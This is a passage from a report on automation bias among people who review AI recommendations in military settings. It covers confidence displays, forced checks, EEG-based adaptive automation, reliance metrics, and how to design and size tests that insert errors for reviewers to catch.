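Even perfect use of the confidence labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. The participants' unaided accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.9. If their own evidence was independent of the software's, an ideal decision-maker with that sensitivity who knew only that the software was right 75 percent of the time would have been right on 86.5 percent of missions. Using the labels as well would have raised this to 88.1 percent. The ideal decision-maker would also have accepted 58 percent of the wrong advice labelled highly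 confident, while the participants accepted 36 percent. For someone with a d' of 1, the labels would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.6.

Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. In their second experiment, 56 students had eight seconds to steer away from another ship. An aid recommended turns and was right 75 percent of the time. The half of the students who saw its confidence as a percentage followed 60.6 percent of its wrong advice, while the other half followed 51.3 percent. The true effect could be anything from a drop of about 8 points to a rise of about 26, so the experiment does not show that the display did harm.

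The aid's confidence percentages were also a poor guide to its accuracy. The aid reported 65 to 69 percent confidence on difficult problems, where it was right 59 percent of the time, and 75 to 80 percent on easy ones, where it was always right. A participant who relied on that ten-point difference would have badly underestimated how much more reliable the advice was on easy problems. Designers should display confidence percentages only if testing shows that they match the software's accuracy in current conditions.

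Reviewers can also respond to a confidence display by following a simple rule. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they could see how the aid's confidence changed. But many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, so they rejected some advice that was right.

### Requiring a check

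A designer can require reviewers to complete another step before they can accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such requirements to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and having to name an alternative explanation. It reports that requiring people to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective requirements frustrating or cumbersome. Marusich and colleagues likewise cite a 2025 comparison by Bo and others in which some measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

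Reviewers soon learn to satisfy a general requirement, such as ticking a box labelled "I have checked the evidence", without thinking. A better requirement is a question that the reviewer can answer only by looking at the evidence. For example, before an officer could fire, the console might require them to press "climbing", "level" or "descending", and warn them if the answer contradicted the radar record. This could have exposed the false reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending. It would not have helped the Patriot crew, who needed information from another source.

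At 200 recommendations an hour, the question would add ten minutes of work every hour if it took three seconds to answer, and staffing would have to allow for that. Asking it only when the answer could change the decision would take less time. The designer also has to decide whether officers can skip the question when a missile is about to hit. If the controls stay locked until the officer answers, the ship could lose its chance to fire. But if officers can skip the question whenever they feel rushed, they may skip it when they most need it.

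Requiring reviewers to look for reasons against the advice could also make them reject correct recommendations more often, so a test of this requirement has to count those rejections.

### Adjusting automation to the operator's attention

Long periods of watching reliable software can make people inattentive. Adaptive automation is meant to prevent this by giving them more of the work when their attention drops. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) built a system that used EEG to determine when to do this.

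Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers each managed simulated traffic for two 45-minute periods. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level, and the controller mostly watched. In the other, the system calculated a vigilance score from the controller's EEG and adjusted the automation every five minutes. When the score was mostly low, controllers had to issue more instructions themselves and answer questions about the traffic. The display also highlighted aircraft that an eye tracker showed they had not looked at for some time.

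The share of time the system classified as low vigilance fell from 60 percent to 39 percent. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner. But the researchers had no measure of how well the controllers did their job, because the automation at its highest level handled nearly everything. The main result, the fall in low vigilance, was also measured with the same score that controlled the automation.

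To calibrate the score, the researchers treated the first five minutes of a 15-minute session as high vigilance and the last five as low. They also asked two questions during the first five minutes to keep the controllers alert. The score may therefore reflect differences other than vigilance between the beginning and end of a session.

The trial also cannot show that the EEG was necessary. Controllers might have stayed just as alert if the automation had handed them work at random times, and Di Flumeri and colleagues say future studies should include this comparison. Four of the ten authors worked for BrainSigns, a company with an interest in such systems, which is another reason to want an independent trial with more people.

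A system that updates every five minutes might help keep a crew alert during a quiet watch, but it is too slow to respond during a twenty-second decision. It could also do harm if it handed work back to a drowsy officer just as an attack began. A simpler use of eye tracking is to record whether reviewers looked at the altitude before accepting a label. The record would identify reviewers who cannot have checked the altitude on the screen, though it would not prove that the others understood it.

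### Measuring behaviour

Reviewers' stated trust in the software would be a poor guide to how they use it. In the first ship-navigation experiment, the correlation between students' trust in the aid and how often they followed it was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in behaviour. The puzzle-solvers who answered first became more confident after reading explanations, but no more accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and argues for measuring whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. The participants in 20 of those studies were novices, so the results may not apply to trained crews.

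When reviewers judge before seeing the advice, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four results:

| | Changes the first answer | Keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right, advice wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| **First answer wrong, advice right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |

Cases where the reviewer's first answer already matches the advice belong in neither row, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the advice. Including these cases probably inflated the count of rejected advice in the West Point study.

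When reviewers see the AI's advice together with the evidence, testers have no unaided first answer to compare with the final one. They can instead give reviewers similar cases without advice. If reviewers misidentify 15 percent of contacts on their own and 40 percent when the AI's label is wrong, the wrong label accounts for about 25 percentage points of the error rate.

### A test with inserted errors

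*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues inserted errors into suggestions that radiologists believed came from an AI system. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with these suggestions. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the shares were 82 and 46 percent.

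A military test could follow these steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers. Include real mistakes by the software, because invented ones may be easier to notice. Only reviewers in a simulator, or at consoles that cannot fire, should see them.
2. Have reviewers judge a random share of the cases without advice.
3. Mix right and wrong recommendations in random order. Send them at the rate expected in operations, alongside the reviewers' other duties.
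4. Record how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, how long each decision takes, and how often they run out of time.
5. Repeat the test when the software changes. A new version may make fewer mistakes but different ones, and reviewers may keep looking for the old ones. A change in sensors, display, workload or theatre is also a reason to repeat it.

The limits on accepting wrong recommendations and on rejecting right ones should come from the override rule and be set together. In signal detection theory, a reviewer with a d' of 2 can accept fewer than 10 percent of wrong recommendations only by rejecting at least 24 percent of right ones. Accepting fewer than 1 percent would mean rejecting at least 63 percent of right ones. If the organisation cannot tolerate that many rejections, it has to give reviewers better evidence.

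### How many wrong recommendations to include

If reviewers accept a share p of wrong recommendations, and the trials are independent, the chance that they accept none of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 percent, the chance of accepting none of 29 is 4.7 percent. A test in which reviewers see 29 wrong recommendations and accept none therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that they accept fewer than 10 percent. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 percent takes 299. If they accept one or two, the test has to be larger:

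| Wrong recommendations accepted | Number needed to support "below 10%" | Number needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 29 | 299 |
| **1** | 46 | 473 |
| **2** | 61 | 628 |

Testers must choose the number of trials in advance, because the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough. The same numbers apply to rejections of right recommendations. Testers need to measure both errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would pass a test that counted only accepted wrong recommendations.

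Trials with the same reviewer are rarely independent, since someone who misses one error is more likely than others to miss the next. Suppose ten reviewers see 30 wrong recommendations each and accept none of the 300. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides only about as much information as 77 independent trials. It would then support a claim that reviewers accept fewer than about 4 percent of wrong recommendations, rather than the 1 percent that 300 independent trials would support. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no acceptances, so they have to use other data. Using more reviewers with fewer trials each reduces the problem.

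### Why a good result may not last

Errors are usually much more common in a test than in service. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that people tend to monitor highly reliable automation less closely, so a test in which a third of the recommendations are wrong will probably make reviewers look more careful than they are on duty. If the software is right 94 percent of the time, a test needs about 483 recommendations to include 29 wrong ones and about 4,983 to include 299. At 200 recommendations an hour, the larger test would take about 25 hours. Testers could spread it over several weeks of exercises, or accept a higher error rate and treat the result as optimistic.

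The first error may also change how reviewers respond to later ones. In experiments with an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated industrial process, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that the aid's failures affected users more strongly than its reliable performance did. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) compared people experiencing their first failure with people experiencing their second. Someone who has just caught an inserted error is more alert than an officer who has not seen an error for a month. To find out how people handle an unexpected error, testers would need to analyze the first error each reviewer encounters separately from later ones, and 29 such errors would require 29 reviewers.

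Reviewers who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. Testers can check for this by comparing review times. If reviewers take fifteen seconds per recommendation in the test but six on an ordinary watch with the same workload, the test result does not show how they perform on an ordinary watch. Planting unannounced errors in routine exercises would give a better estimate of ordinary performance, provided the crew had agreed in advance that this might happen.

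Reviewers may also become worse at the task after months of relying on the software. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that surgeons could lose their judgement in this way, although it is hard to say how quickly. Manzey and colleagues found that people who had used the most automated version of their aid had difficulty when they returned to manual work. A reviewer who can no longer identify aircraft unaided cannot independently check the label. Testers can find out whether this is happening by repeating the cases without advice often enough to see a trend.

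### Training on system failures

Telling people that software can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with software that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while others only heard that this might happen. Those who had experienced the missed alarms later monitored the plant more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the software's diagnoses no more than the others did, and were just as likely to act on wrong ones.

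The experiment had only 24 participants and could have missed a modest benefit, but it suggests that people learn to guard against the specific failure they have experienced. Crews who train only with missed detections may therefore still fire on an airliner that the software has labelled hostile. They also need to practise with wrong labels that the software presents with high confidence, and with errors like those it makes in real use.

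Such training is unlikely to eliminate over-reliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The plant experiment supports a weaker claim, since training did reduce one kind of error there. But the review's conclusion is still a good reason to test crews after training rather than assume it worked.

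Training can also make crews too suspicious. If a crew's last three exercises all included wrong hostile labels, its members may hesitate over a real missile. The training should include correct warnings that look doubtful, and testers should check afterwards whether the crew has started rejecting more of them.
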